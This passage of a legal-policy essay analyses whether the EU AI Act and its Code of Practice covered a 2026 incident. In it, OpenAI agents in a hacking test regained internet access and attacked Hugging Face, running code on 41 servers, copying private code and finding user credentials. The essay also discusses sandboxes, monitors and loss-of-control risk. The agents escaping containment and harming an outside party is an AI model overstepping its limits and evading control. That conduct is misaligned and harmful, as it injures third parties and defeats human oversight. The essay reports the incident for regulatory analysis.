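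A company could also argue that an unreleased research model is not legally a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, according to SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*.

### Duties for the most capable models

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). That is a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

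Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure the model and its infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The systemic risks include those from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

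These duties took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, almost three weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets out these duties in a few lines. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet them, and its safety and security chapter covers the models with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists four dangers that companies following the chapter must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The July attack involved both loss of control and a cyberattack.

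The code covers work inside a company in more detail than the Act does. Pistillo (2025) quotes the relevant passages in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for Apollo Research. Companies must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and may continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must tell the AI Office how they have used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The code also counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

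Companies must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. California's law requires a company only to describe how it uses outside assessors. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

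Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which is slightly too strong, because the Act reserves that presumption for official European technical standards. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing does not change the scope of the Act, so the code's passages on development do not bring exempt research under the Act.

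### The research model under the Act

About 95% of the agents involved in the July incident ran on OpenAI's internal-only research model. The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, argues that OpenAI probably had no duty to report what the agents did. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters reasons that the exemption in Article 2(8) applies because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers this gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

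This argument is strong for the research model. The best reply is that Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before release or use, and a company that never releases a model could otherwise claim the exemption forever. Pistillo argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system to work internally, for example when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union" or when staff in Europe use the output of a system running in the United States. The system would then be exempt only if its sole purpose was scientific research. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

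This reply is stronger for other internal models than for the one in the July test. Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment is probably exempt, and a hacking evaluation is testing. The reply would apply to the July model only if OpenAI had also been using it for ordinary work, with some connection to Europe. Pistillo's main arguments also concern AI systems, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a model.

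Recital 97 of the Act partly closes that gap. It exempts companies from the model rules when they use their own model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. By implication, the rules may cover a model that a company needs to make what it sells. A lawyer could try this argument against OpenAI, which uses its hacking tests to design safeguards for public products, but it would be a weak basis for a fine.

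The model's origins could matter more. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the life of a single model includes a large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) and everything the provider later does with the result. If the research model came from the same run as a model that OpenAI sold in Europe, the AI Office could treat the research model as a version of that product. The office would need the training records to argue this, and it can request them.

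### GPT-5.6 Sol under the Act

Nearly all the other agents ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Küsters does not discuss Sol, although Tech Policy Press had reported in July that two OpenAI models were involved.

From the day OpenAI first offered Sol in the EU, OpenAI had all the duties of a provider, and Article 2(8) no longer exempted its tests of the model. If Sol was on sale in the EU by 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, the exemption does not apply. Switching off the filters does not change this, because the filters are separate from the model.

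OpenAI could reply that it was testing a new system, which combined Sol with tools and instructions that no customer received. That might exempt the system, but OpenAI would still be the provider of the model. It could also argue that Sol played little part, since it ran only about 35 of the 700 attacking agents if its share of them was the same as its share of all the agents involved. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and it sets no minimum share.

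In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Sol's involvement makes both conclusions plausible. If OpenAI had run the test with the research model alone, Hugging Face would probably have suffered similar damage, but the case for a duty to report would have been far weaker.

### Whether the harm was serious enough

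Even for Sol, OpenAI had to report only if the incident met the Act's definition of serious.

| Outcome that makes an incident serious | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, since Hugging Face shut the agents out and kept operating |
| A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Arguable, if the agents exposed Europeans' personal data |
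| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, since agents ran code on 41 production servers and copied private code |

The third outcome may fit best, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and the agents had found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users. But the AI Office would have to show that someone broke a specific rule. The code supports a broader reading, since its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have little purpose if a cyberattack could never be serious in itself.

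OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack, so its earlier notice to the Commission easily met the code's deadline if it counted as a report.

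In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and companies will judge this first until the Commission or a court clarifies it.

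### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request information, access models to evaluate them, require a company to fix problems, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's transparency law allows at most $1 million per violation.

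The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, confirms that the EU did not roll back anything already in force.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures and has applied since 10 August. The AI Office can demand source code, model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

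The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This could make it harder to appoint METR or Apollo Research, which have the most experience of such work partly because the companies have given them access. The experts must also keep confidential information secret, so the public might learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from METR's reports. However, the AI Office can act on the results.

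In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence appears to show that a company has broken the Act. It can, for example, keep a model off the market. That would put heavy pressure on a company about to launch a product, but would not affect a model the company never plans to sell. The Commission could try to order other measures, such as stopping a test, but would first have to show that the Act covers the test.

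Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of the end of the conduct if it continued, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). If the Commission imposed a fine for the July attack itself, the company could object that the AI Office had no power to impose fines at the time. The Commission could more easily punish a failure that continued after 2 August.

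### How the AI Office has used its powers

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis by Zhang Ying, reports that the requests concerned systemic risk and went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

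According to the European Commission, its Scientific Panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Among other things, it asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

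The AI Office can learn a good deal by asking about these topics, even while the dispute over Article 2(8) is unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk in Europe, and the same sandboxes, monitors and security teams often serve both released and unreleased models. A company could still refuse to answer questions that concern only exempt research. The office would then have to decide whether to test the exemption in court, where a defeat could confirm the gap for years.

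The office also has few people for the task. The Next Web reported in July that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff, about as many as METR. Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández wrote for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on safety. Insiders may help, since people who work with AI providers can now report possible violations to the office through a secure channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees like the two who warned OpenAI's executives could use it.

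### The case for the exemption and ways to narrow it

Lawmakers exempted research because, according to Recital 25, the Act should "respect freedom of science" and should not "undermine research and development activity". Researchers train many models that produce nothing useful, and they would try fewer ideas if they had to document each one like a product. The exemption also protects safety testing, because a company would have a reason to test less thoroughly if every alarming result led to an official inquiry.

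These are good reasons to exempt an experiment while its effects stay inside the laboratory. They are much weaker once agents attack outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to share the risks of OpenAI's research. The exemption also applies regardless of scale, so it covers both a doctoral student's prototype and a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, although only the hacking test is likely to endanger anyone else.

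Pistillo's interpretation would narrow the exemption without a new law, if the Commission and the courts accepted it. The Act would then cover many of the models that companies use for their own AI research. A test run before internal use would probably remain exempt, and the July test may have been one. Zhang expects lawmakers to go further and create a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training or testing a model. These companies would have to monitor chains of thought, isolate networks in two layers and report cybersecurity incidents. Such rules would address the causes of the July attack more directly, but a law that names particular techniques may soon be outdated.

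The most modest proposal, from Küsters, is to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. Air-accident investigators already cover test flights as well as certified operations. A duty to report would not stop companies from running experiments. If it applied only when a model escaped or harmed someone, it also would not penalize companies for discovering dangerous abilities in secure tests.

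Küsters suggests that the Commission could do this through the Code of Practice, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. But guidance cannot override Article 2(8), and the code applies only to companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act but left Article 2(8) unchanged, so a duty on every developer would probably require another amendment.
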